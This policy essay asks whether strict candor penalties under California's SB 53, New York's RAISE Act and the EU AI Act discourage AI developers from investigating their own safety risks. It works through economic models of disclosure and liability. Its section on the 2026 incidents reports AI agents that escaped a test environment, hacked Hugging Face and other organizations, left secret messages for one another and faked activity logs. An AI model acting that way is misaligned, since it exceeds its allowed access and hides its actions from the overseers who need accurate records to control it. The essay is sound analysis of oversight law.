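# Whether strict candor penalties deter AI developers from investigating their own safety risks

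## What candor rules are and what AI developers must disclose today

A candor rule is a legal duty to give a regulator true and complete safety information. A candor penalty is the sanction for a false, misleading or incomplete disclosure, separate from any sanction for the hazard itself. Nuclear power and aviation regulators have long enforced such duties, but the duties are new for the companies that build the most capable AI models. California's rules began to apply in January 2026, the European Union gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026, and New York's rules will begin to apply in January 2027.

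A company can disclose only what it knows, so harsh penalties for inaccurate disclosures might make it safer for a company to know less about its own risks. Critics of harsh penalties think this effect is real and serious. Defenders think that honest companies have little to fear and that leniency mostly protects companies that hide what they know. Others would penalize companies that fail to investigate and be more lenient with those that investigate and disclose what they find.

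Suppose a developer has spent six months testing a new model as an agent, which means letting it run programs and use computer networks to complete long tasks. The tests have produced ten million pages of logs, most of which nobody has read. The law requires the developer to report serious incidents that it discovers. The logs may or may not show that an agent escaped its test environment and broke into someone else's server. If the developer reads them and finds a break-in, it may have to report it accurately and create a written record that others can use against it. If it doesn't read them, it may have no duty to report anything. Reading the logs is clearly better for safety, but whether the law also encourages it depends on how the rules are worded.

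Reading those logs would be one form of internal safety investigation, a developer's own search for risks. Other forms are red-teaming (trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses), capability testing, and incident review, which reconstructs how something went wrong. Such work can also reveal near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

### From the search to the penalty

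Several things have to happen before the unread archive can lead to a fine, starting with the developer searching it. Unless a law requires the search, nobody can punish the developer merely for declining. A developer that declines to avoid learning something it would have to disclose, or that others could use against it, is choosing deliberate ignorance. A legislature can prohibit that choice by imposing a duty to investigate, which a company breaches by not looking for problems, even if there were none to find.

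Reporting deadlines often start when somebody discovers a problem, so it matters who counts as having discovered it, and when. If an engineer notices an odd network request and her manager accepts three weeks later that it was a break-in, the deadline may run from either date, depending on the rule's wording. Developers can also have models read their logs, and it is unclear what a company has "discovered" when a model flags a line that no employee opens.

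Recording the finding creates a different exposure, because a memo turns a suspicion into evidence. A company could search diligently and still write down as little as possible. A candor penalty applies only at the reporting stage, if the company fails to report, reports late, gives a false account, or gives a true account that omits the worst part. The last step is repair, which a developer can make without telling the regulator. This "quiet fix" makes its own model safer, but other developers whose models have the same flaw don't learn about it.

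Lawmakers can attach both relief and punishment to these steps. Self-disclosure credit reduces or eliminates the penalty for a company that finds, reports and corrects its own violation. A non-punitive reporting program goes further by limiting punishment of people or companies that report safety problems promptly and in good faith. Either may be a safe harbor, which legally protects only those who meet stated conditions.

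### What "strict" can mean

A "strict" candor penalty may mean a severe one, with large fines or prison. It may also mean a no-fault one, which applies even when the error or omission was honest and reasonable, or a broad one, which covers what a company left out as well as what it got wrong.

A rule can have one of these properties without the others. A prison term for knowingly lying to an inspector is severe, but a developer that reads its logs and reports them truthfully has no reason to fear it. A fine of a thousand dollars a day for any inaccuracy, however innocent, is no-fault but trivial for a large company. The penalty most likely to deter honest searching, if any does, is one that is no-fault, broad and large enough to matter. Under such a rule, each finding gives the developer something else it could be penalized for describing incompletely. A developer that reads a tenth of its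 archive and reports what it saw has given an incomplete account almost by definition, while a competitor that read nothing has no account to get wrong. Raising the maximum fine for deliberate lies doesn't create this problem, at least if investigators and courts can tell a lie from a mistake.

### Penalties for the disclosure and penalties for the hazard

The owner of the server that the agent broke into can sue over the damage whether or not the developer told a regulator anything. In that lawsuit, an internal memo showing that staff had known about the hole in the test environment since February would be very useful evidence of negligence. Prosecutors might act too. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, by the Reuters journalists Merken and Scarcella (2026), describes how the US Justice Department could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed its system's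 misconduct. In both cases, the liability would be for the hazard. A candor penalty would apply only if the developer's account to the regulator was missing or wrong.

The distinction matters because a developer can avoid nearly all candor penalties by telling the truth, but the same truthful report may increase its exposure on the other two counts. If lawyers advise a company not to read its logs because plaintiffs might obtain the findings, a softer candor penalty would not change that advice. Limiting how others may use the findings would address the problem more directly.

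Current AI laws offer little protection of that kind. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, though CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor will see their contents, possibly with trade secrets redacted. New York has a similar exemption. Neither statute bars a plaintiff from seeking the underlying records in a lawsuit or a court from admitting them. In the EU, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That position does not shield a company from the facts it reports.

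### What the rules require

California, New York and the EU now impose disclosure duties written for developers of advanced AI. The state figures below come from California's *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) and the bill that rewrote New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026). The EU fines come from Article 101 of the AI Act.

| Law | Applies from | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
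|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from a determination, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

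California's law covers "frontier developers", meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without human supervision. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misstate their compliance with their own published safety frameworks. Only these larger developers face the civil penalty, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

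The ban exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that honestly believed its model could not help build a weapon is therefore safe if its testing was competent, but may not be if its testing was careless. This means the penalty for false statements depends on fault. An analysis from the California Assembly lists the exception among the bill's amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. These two amendments softened the rule in two of the three senses of "strict".

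The law is less clear about honest omissions. Saying nothing is not a statement, but leaving out a fact can make a statement misleading. The good-faith exception covers only statements. The penalty clause also covers failing to report an incident and failing to transmit a compliant document, with no exception for honest error. A developer could therefore owe a penalty for reasonably but wrongly deciding that an incident was not reportable, although the amount depends on the severity of the violation. The same developer owes nothing for an incident it never noticed, such as one recorded in the archive of unread logs, because the 15-day reporting period begins on discovery.

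California only indirectly requires AI developers to look for risks. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, including risk from using its models internally. If the framework promises a monthly log review, skipping the review is a violation, but the developer decides what to promise. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* criticizes the statute for neither defining an adequate assessment nor mandating particular tests. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Unless its framework commits it to making an assessment, a company can make none and have nothing to summarize. This gives developers some incentive to promise little, and perhaps to avoid calling a piece of work an assessment.

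Comments on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* contain an early argument about whether the false-statement penalty would lead developers to say less about catastrophic risk. Developers could say less without investigating less, and the two effects call for different evidence.

New York's law copies most of California's, including the ban on false statements and its exception. In California, the deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it. In New York, the deadline also starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay reporting by declining to draw that conclusion. It can still delay by deliberately not learning the facts. New York also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each listed risk. This leaves less room for vague promises,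 but the developer still chooses the tests.

New York also has a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in a company's registration, with no stated exception for good faith. This is the closest either state comes to a no-fault candor penalty, but the registration covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the clause has little to do with safety findings. The more important unknown is whether New York's regulator will add reporting duties that neither legislature has written. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law-firm summary, contrasts that regulator's broad rulemaking power with the narrower powers of California's.

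The EU's regime is stricter than California's in more than one way. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or that fails to comply with a formal request for information. The word "incomplete" explicitly makes omissions punishable. Because the rule covers negligence, a provider can be fined for an honest mistake, but not if it took reasonable care, or at least it should not be. This fault standard is close to California's rule for statements, and the larger difference is in the size of the fines. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum of 3% is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

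Under Article 55, the EU also requires providers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", to evaluate their models, conduct and document adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. The article, as quoted by act legal, also requires them to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents. Article 55 therefore creates a duty to investigate, which a provider could breach by not testing. The extent of this duty is less clear. The article doesn't specify what share of an archive a provider must read, and a company that red-teams its model thoroughly before release might argue that it has met the duty.

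US federal law has no equivalent. Merken and Scarcella found no general duty to disclose alarming test results before concrete harm has occurred, though bills pending in Congress would create one. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, can pursue a developer that conceals known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards.

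Under FTC law, deception does not require intent, so a misleading safety claim or omission can be illegal even if the developer acted in good faith. But a first offense usually leads to an order to stop, and civil fines mostly apply to companies that violate an existing order or rule. Lying to a federal agency is a crime under a separate law, which requires a knowing and willful falsehood. None of these laws imposes a general duty on developers to look for dangers in their models. A company that advertises thorough testing without doing it risks a deception charge, but it can avoid that risk by dropping the claim.

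### The Hugging Face incident in California and Brussels

The first serious test of these rules came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At a hearing on 10 August, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara (2026), argues from this contrast that current rules do not reliably reveal such events.

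Press accounts of the hearing give no detailed reasons, but most of them can be found in the statute. California recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it meets the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The legislature meant that category to cover unsupervised cyberattacks, but this one was, as far as anyone has reported, much too small. According to the California Assembly analysis, amendments had narrowed some incident categories to those that actually result in harm, which seems to be why break-ins that injure no one are excluded.

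The remaining category arguably applies. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like deception of the developer. The exclusion for evaluations belongs to this category alone, although Mission Local describes it as limiting the whole reporting duty, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to elicit deception. Officials may have thought the episode did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A court could disagree, and the Attorney General has opened an investigation into the hack.

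If a real intrusion into another company falls below California's threshold, most of what a log review is likely to find will too, so the fear of having to file an incident report should rarely keep a developer from reading its archived logs. The threshold also means that the state learns little. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A lack of reports could mean that there were no incidents, that the incidents were too small to count, or that nobody looked.

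The EU's test is vaguer than California's. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, including serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights, but gives no casualty figures. Lawyers disagree about whether the hack qualified. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) gives the opposing view in its title. One reason for doubt is that the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and these agents escaped from an internal test.

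OpenAI's reasons for notifying are not public, but its incentives are easy to infer. The definition was uncertain, the possible fine was large, and the company disclosed the hack publicly anyway, so withholding the notification would have concealed nothing. Its conduct in other cases fits this explanation. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed no formal report about its agents' activity on the software registry RubyGems, which independent researchers revealed, or about their use of a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv inferred that the company interprets "serious incident" rather narrowly. OpenAI said that its agents had done harmless tasks on RubyGems and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim of attempted exploitation.

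In October the inquiry moved from voluntary reports to questions that companies must answer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organizations. The Office sent them requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a summary of that story in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers still contest whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). If the requests are formal ones under the Act, an incomplete answer can now bring a separate fine. How completely either company can answer depends on how many of its logs it has read.

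## The argument that harsh penalties reward not looking

A company that finds a flaw can avoid the consequences of reporting it by keeping quiet. Critics of harsh candor penalties argue that if the penalty for concealment is so severe that no company dares to keep quiet, the only way left to avoid those consequences is not to look for flaws.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to AI in one sentence of *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warning that a legal duty to disclose safety-test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They give no evidence that any developer has reacted that way. They also expect the outside scrutiny that comes with reporting to give careless developers a reason to spend more on safety. They would protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in reporting, but they still support penalties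 for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, recommends a similar mixture: mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, a voluntary and anonymized database for reports, and government action to clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier. Insurers and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic helped write it, although not every author endorses every claim.

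The fuller theory comes from older work on consumer products, corporate crime and toxic chemicals. Much of that work concerns penalties for the hazard itself, so applying it to candor penalties takes some extra steps of reasoning.

### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model firms that don't know how dangerous their products are but can pay to find out, at a cost that varies from firm to firm. Buyers cannot observe the danger or tell whether a firm that discloses nothing has tested its product.

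When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes a good test result and keeps quiet about a bad one. Buyers understand this and think less of silent firms, but only somewhat, because some silent firms haven't tested. A firm with a bad result can pass for one of these. Mandatory disclosure removes that option, which makes a test less valuable to the firm, so fewer firms pay for one.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Its profit formula follows from the straight-line demand curve that Polinsky and Shavell use in an appendix. Suppose a product does its buyer either 2 or 6 units of harm, with equal probability, and the firm earns (10 − h)², where h is the harm that buyers expect. Suppose also that, under voluntary disclosure, half of the silent firms have not tested their product and half are hiding a bad result. Buyers then expect 5 units of harm from a silent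 firm's product, the average of 4 for an untested product and 6 for a bad one.

| | Profit after a good result | Profit after a bad result | Profit without a test | Average gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 64 | 25 | 25 | 19.5 |
| Mandatory disclosure | 64 | 16 | 36 | 4 |

A firm whose test would cost 10 runs it under the voluntary rule and skips it under the mandatory one, which reduces the gain from testing by 15.5. Only 4.5 of that reduction comes from having to publish bad results. The other 11 comes from the higher profit of a firm that never tested. When everyone obeys a disclosure duty, buyers assume that a firm that reports nothing knows nothing, because it would have had to disclose what it knew, and so they think better of an untested product. An AI developer that has found no dangerous capability because it barely looked could benefit in the same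 way from a law that penalizes false statements about risk.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing always has some value to a firm that must publish the result, because knowing the risk lets it set a better price. The duty to disclose therefore discourages only tests that cost more than that value. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) had earlier studied the case in which testing is free, in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that can test for free does so whether or not disclosure is mandatory.

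Fewer tests do not necessarily leave the public worse off. Buyers miss some favorable results that firms would have paid to discover, but they learn all the unfavorable results from the firms that still test. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better overall, and find no simple condition that determines which one is.

Several assumptions limit how far this applies to AI. The model has no fine and assumes that firms comply with the duty, which requires that the state can at least sometimes tell whether a firm has the information. So the duty itself reduces testing. The severity of the penalty matters only as far as it makes firms comply, and a fine too small to do that would leave the amount of testing unchanged.

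Nobody in the model repairs anything after a test, either. Information in the model helps because buyers choose better products, whereas the main reason to read an AI agent's logs is to stop the agent from breaking into another server. The model also assumes that the people at risk are the firm's own customers, who stop buying when they learn of a danger. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that ended with a break-in. When strangers bear the harm, a developer may lose fewer sales from bad news than the model implies, although it may pay more in court.

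The result also depends on the liability rule. It holds when firms owe nothing for the harm their products cause. It also holds under negligence, because firms in the model take proper care and so never have to pay. Under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm however careful it was, the two disclosure rules have identical effects, because buyers know they will receive compensation and no longer care how risky the product is.

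Finally, the model excludes the obvious solution, in which the government orders firms to run the right tests. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a regulator could do this perfectly, it should also require disclosure. They doubt regulators know enough, citing US rules that make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. An AI regulator deciding which red-teaming to require would probably know less about the product than the regulators who wrote the bicycle rule did.

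### How searching can raise a company's expected penalties

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a bad test result can reduce a firm's sales, but on average the gains from good results outweigh that loss. Once a result can also lead to fines or lawsuits, the firm may prefer not to test even when testing is free. Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) gave this problem its usual name, "perverse effects", and Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) explains it with a worked example.

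Suppose a company pays a fixed fine for every employee offense that the government detects, however hard the company tried to prevent it. Monitoring employees lowers the company's expected fines by deterring some offenses, but raises them by helping the government detect the rest. For example, if five employees offend without monitoring and the government detects each offense with probability 1/5, the company expects to pay one fine. If monitoring reduces the number of offenders to three but raises the probability of detection to 1/2, the company expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of the monitoring.

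Monitoring has prevented two of the five offenses but left the company worse off. No fine is large enough to make this company monitor, because a larger fine increases the amount that monitoring adds to its expected fines. Monitoring adds $5 million if the fine is $10 million per offense, and $50 million if it is $100 million.

In Arlen and Kraakman's second example, by contrast, a larger fine gives the company more reason to monitor. Monitoring cuts the number of offenses from five to two and raises the probability of detection only to 1/3, so expected fines fall from one fine to two thirds of a fine. The company still has too little reason to monitor, because it saves only a third of a fine while the public avoids three offenses. Whether bigger penalties discourage searching therefore depends on whether searching reduces offenses by a larger factor than it raises the probability of detection,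 and that will differ between kinds of misconduct. The argument gives no general reason to think that raising a fine backfires.

The argument also depends on the fine being the same for a company that polices itself and one that doesn't. Arlen and Kraakman conclude that the law should instead reduce penalties for companies that monitor and report. The argument further depends on some risk that the government will obtain what the company finds. That risk can exist even if the company volunteers nothing. Arlen and Kraakman mention the trading firm Princeton Newport, where the government took evidence of alleged wrongdoing from the firm's own documents and recordings of its traders' telephone calls.

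The argument so far concerns penalties for the misconduct itself. Candor penalties matter here because they affect how often findings reach the government, and Arlen and Kraakman list heavy penalties for failing to report among the ways a government can get companies to hand them over. Suppose a strict candor rule raised the probability of detection in the first example from 1/2 to 3/4. If three employees still offended, the monitoring company would expect to pay two and a quarter fines instead of one and a half, even if it told the regulator everything and never paid a candor penalty. The higher chance of detection would presumably deter some of the three, which would lower that figure.

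That last effect may be weaker for AI agents. Brokers who know that their firm records calls have a personal reason to behave, because they can lose their jobs or go to prison. A developer cannot threaten a model this way. Reading logs reduces an agent's break-ins mainly if the developer then retrains the model or closes the hole in the test environment. How the law treats a company after it finds a problem therefore matters even more for AI agents than for brokers.

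### Harms that only the company can trace

In Arlen and Kraakman's example, the government catches a fifth of the offenses without the company's help. The incentive to stay ignorant is stronger where outsiders would catch almost nothing. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) describes such a situation. Someone exposed to a chemical may develop cancer decades later. To win a lawsuit, they must produce research showing that the chemical can cause that kind of illness. Injured people can rarely afford this research, and government laboratories rarely get to it. The manufacturer is best placed to do the research, and if it does none, there is usually no case, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

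A manufacturer that tests its products faces a "penalty for knowledge", because its studies might reveal a danger and supply evidence that plaintiffs would otherwise lack. Some courts excuse a company whose research was state of the art, meaning it reflected all the knowledge available at the time. But courts disagree on whether this defense exists and what it requires, and plaintiffs often choose the court. A company whose testing falls slightly short can lose the protection and still face its own adverse results at trial, and an AI developer that has read only a tenth of its logs could be in a similar position.

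Wagner's evidence is that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce when the article appeared. The figure fits the theory, but it can't show how much of the ignorance liability caused. Testing costs money, competitors can use the results for free, and regulators at the time required little testing. Wagner blames the liability rules only "in part", along with market and regulatory failures.

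Wagner (2004) extends the argument from lawsuits to regulation. She argues that existing laws don't require companies to assess the harm they might cause, and impose additional regulation on those that do. When the stakes are high, she adds, companies will also spend money on discrediting public research that implicates them. Unlike most critics of harsh penalties, Wagner would use liability to make companies investigate what they have deliberately left unknown, as well as disclose what they know (*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, 2022).

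Wagner states two limits to the theory of toxic ignorance. It covers only harms that stay hidden for a long time, since victims can more easily prove an immediate injury or a rare disease that only one substance causes. It also requires the company to believe that nobody else will do the research.

AI meets these conditions in some cases but not others. An agent that attacks another company's server leaves traces there, and the victim has good reason to study them. Independent researchers, not OpenAI, revealed what OpenAI's agents had done on RubyGems. A developer that leaves its logs unread in the hope that nobody else will notice an intrusion is taking a real risk. The risk is smaller when the misconduct stays inside the developer's own systems, as when an agent deceives the staff who supervise it or falsifies records of an experiment. Outsiders cannot find such misconduct without access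 to those systems, and it may be the best early evidence that a model is dangerous.

### The developer's choice in numbers

A simple model can combine these ideas and separate the candor penalty from the other costs of a finding. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real company.

A developer that investigates pays *c* and finds a hazard with probability *p*. It can then fix the hazard quietly at a cost of *F*, but the regulator later discovers the concealment with probability *q* and imposes a candor penalty *S*. Or it can disclose the hazard at a cost of *D*, which includes the repair, any enforcement over the hazard, and lawsuits. An honest disclosure may still leave something out, and the regulator imposes *S* for an honest omission with probability *e*. A developer that doesn't investigate pays none of this but leaves any hazard in place, with an expected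 liability of *H* if there is one.

On average, then, a quiet fix costs *F* + *qS* and disclosure costs *D* + *eS*. The developer picks the cheaper of the two, so it looks only if

*c* + *p* × min(*F* + *qS*, *D* + *eS*) < *pH*.

Suppose that *c* = 1, *F* = 5, *D* = 60 and *H* = 40, all in millions of dollars. A search finds a hazard one time in ten (*p* = 0.1), and the regulator uncovers a quarter of quiet fixes (*q* = 0.25) and never punishes an honest omission (*e* = 0). The table compares a candor penalty of $20 million with one of $400 million.

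| $ millions | *S* = 20 | *S* = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet fix after a finding | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 100 = 105 |
| Disclosure after a finding | 60 | 60 |
| Expected cost of looking | 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 7 |
| Expected cost of not looking | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | 0.1 × 40 = 4 |
| What the developer does | Looks, and fixes quietly | Does not look |

With the mild penalty, the developer investigates, repairs the flaw and says nothing. The regulator and other developers usually learn nothing, but the hazard is gone. With the harsh penalty, a quiet fix is worse for the developer than disclosure, so it would disclose anything it found. It therefore arranges to find nothing, and the hazard stays. The harsh penalty increases the developer's loss from concealment, as its designers intended, but leaves its loss from ignorance at 4.

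The developer stops looking well before the penalty reaches 400. A search is worthwhile only if dealing with a finding costs less than 30, which is the 40 of liability avoided minus the average search cost of 10 per hazard found. A quiet fix costs less than that only while the penalty is below 100. Between 100 and 220, the developer doesn't look, and it would hide a hazard it found by accident. Above 220, it still doesn't look but would disclose an accidental discovery, so a very harsh penalty does produce some honesty.

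On these numbers, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is much too small to stop anyone from looking for risks. The EU's maximum of €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover is large enough. But the EU requires providers of the most capable models to test them, and the example leaves out any penalty for not looking.

### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that disclosing a hazard costs the developer more than leaving it in place. This can be true even when the hazard could do enormous damage, because *H* is an average over many outcomes. A flaw with a one-in-ten chance of leading to a $400 million judgment has an *H* of $40 million, since the other nine times nothing happens or nobody traces the harm to the developer. The lawsuits and repairs that follow a disclosure may be much more certain.

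If *H* were above 70, the developer would look even under the harsh penalty, and would disclose what it found. The catastrophes that AI statutes describe could easily cost more than that. However, a company cannot lose more than it owns, which limits how much an enormous judgment can add to its incentive to look.

Because *D* exceeds *H*, making the investigation cheaper would not help. Even if models read the logs for free, looking under the harsh penalty would cost 6, compared with 4 for not looking. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm always runs a free test because it loses only sales when it publishes bad news, while this developer also pays for repairs and lawsuits.

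The example also includes no penalty for ignorance itself. A law that punished the failure to search, or one that made disclosure cheaper, would change the comparison. The example further assumes that the developer's ignorance wouldn't make a court less sympathetic after an accident. A jury might be less sympathetic if it heard about ten million unread pages, and the developer's lawyers would have to include that risk in *H*.

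Developers also have nonlegal reasons to look. Customers dislike agents that misbehave, and engineers read logs to improve the next model. In the harsh case, the developer would look if the search were worth at least $2 million more to it than it cost, leaving aside legal consequences. At a company spending billions on models, much ordinary testing would easily meet that threshold. The threshold may be harder to meet for investigations that promise little commercial benefit, such as reconstructing exactly what an agent did to someone else's server, so the theory is most convincing for them.

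The example holds the probability of discovery, *q*, fixed, but a very large penalty might raise it. Employees who know that concealment could cost the company $400 million may be less willing to take part, or more willing to report it if the law pays them to. A higher *q* raises the expected cost of fixing a problem quietly, which gives a developer that can avoid looking for problems more reason to do so. It does nothing to deter that choice unless employees can also report that nobody searched.

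The developer in the example is also willing to conceal, and it investigates under the mild penalty only because it expects to hide what it finds. A developer that would always disclose faces a cost of 7 for looking and 4 for not looking, whether the penalty is 20 or 400. On these numbers, it never looks because of the cost of disclosure. The size of the candor penalty matters to this developer only if honest omissions can bring the same penalty as deliberate concealment. With *e* at 5%, a penalty of 400 raises the expected cost of an honest disclosure from 60 to 80, while a penalty of 20 raises it only to 61.

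## The argument that harsh penalties are needed and deter little

Critics of harsh penalties can call the quiet fix in that example a tolerable result. Defenders reply that the same developer may later decide a repair costs too much, and nobody outside the company would be able to object. They also think companies have so many other reasons to look for safety risks that the penalty will rarely deter them.

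Their argument starts from how little regulators can learn on their own. The Institute for Law & AI describes "a major knowledge gap" between AI companies and governments, and supports mandatory incident reporting because companies may otherwise be reluctant to disclose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, similarly said in August 2026 that regulators depend on what developers choose to tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed the best-known incidents of that summer, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026).

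When outsiders rarely detect concealment, a penalty has to be large to deter it. In the example, a penalty above $220 million makes honesty the better choice for the company if the regulator uncovers one quiet fix in four. If the regulator uncovers only one in twenty, the penalty has to exceed $1.1 billion. Defenders of harsh penalties add that companies can exploit leniency, as an airline did when it used a federal disclosure program to keep flying planes it had not inspected.

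### Reasons to look that have nothing to do with the regulator

A company cannot build a useful AI agent without testing it, and customers want evidence that an agent works before they give it access to their systems. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety records also reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure, because US courts judge negligence by what a reasonable company would have done. They cite research in the nuclear industry in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good records can lower liability and make insurance easier to get. A supporter of incident monitoring quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* says that companies can also reduce their legal exposure by taking part in monitoring and acting on what they learn.

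These are good reasons to test, but they favor some kinds of test more than others. A customer mostly wants to know how often the agent finishes the job, which a few thousand runs will show. If three thousand runs produce no break-ins, the developer can be 95% confident only that break-ins happen in fewer than about one run in a thousand. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs, all of which somebody has to check, and few customers would pay more for that assurance.

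Embarrassing failures are a different problem, because a company may prefer not to have them on record even when they are easy to find. Kierans and colleagues themselves cite research on Japanese nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the system of governance encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". This happened even though plant operators had every commercial reason to know whether their reactors were safe.

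### When liability makes ignorance expensive

Defenders can also argue that lawsuits over harm already punish developers for staying ignorant of their risks. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analyzes when liability gives a firm the right incentive to learn how dangerous its activity is. Strict liability does so because a firm that pays for all the harm it causes weighs the same costs and benefits as the public.

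Suppose a product has a one-in-ten chance of containing a hazard that would do $40 million of harm. Searching for the hazard costs $1 million and repairing it costs $5 million. A strictly liable firm that doesn't search expects to pay $4 million in damages. If it searches, it expects to spend $1.5 million, which covers the search and a one-in-ten chance of needing the repair. It would skip the search only if the search cost more than $3.5 million, and at that price the search would not be worthwhile for the public either.

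Under a negligence rule, liability depends largely on whether the court judges a firm by what it knew or by what it should have known. Repairing every product without investigating would cost $5 million, more than the $4 million of harm this would prevent on average. A firm that never investigated therefore acted reasonably given what it knew, and a court that considers only its actual knowledge will not hold it liable. If the court considers what the firm should have known, it will find the firm liable, since a reasonable firm would have spent the $1 million to investigate.

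| Expected cost to the firm, $ millions | Looks | Does not look |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 1.5 | 4 |
| Negligence, judged by what the firm knew | 1.5 | 0 |
| Negligence, judged by what it should have known | 1.5 | 4 |

California's exception for false statements leans toward the last row, since it protects only statements that were both honest and reasonable. But the calculation assumes that the firm can pay for the harm and that victims can trace the harm to the firm, which the victims of Wagner's chemical manufacturers usually could not do. It also assumes that finding a hazard costs the firm nothing beyond the repair, which the earlier example did not assume.

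The doctrine of willful blindness treats people who deliberately avoid a fact as if they knew it. It is supposed to keep companies from staying ignorant to escape laws that require knowledge, such as the federal ban on knowingly lying to an agency. The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) defined the doctrine in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha had copied a fryer made by its competitor SEB, then hired an attorney to check for patents without telling him that the product was a copy. The Court held that this counted as knowing about SEB's patent. Under its definition, the doctrine applies only if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

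If a developer's monitoring software flags a probable break-in and a manager orders staff to delete the flag without opening the file, that might well satisfy both requirements. A developer that has never paid anyone to read its logs probably satisfies neither, because it has no particular reason to think they contain a break-in and has only failed to look. The Court meant the doctrine to be narrower than recklessness or negligence. According to Mondaq's summary of the ruling, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk is not enough without active efforts to avoid knowing.

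Willful blindness applies to a company that begins to suspect a problem and then avoids investigating it, but not to one that avoids suspicion from the start. It may also give a very cautious company a reason to skip the quick first check that would make it suspicious.

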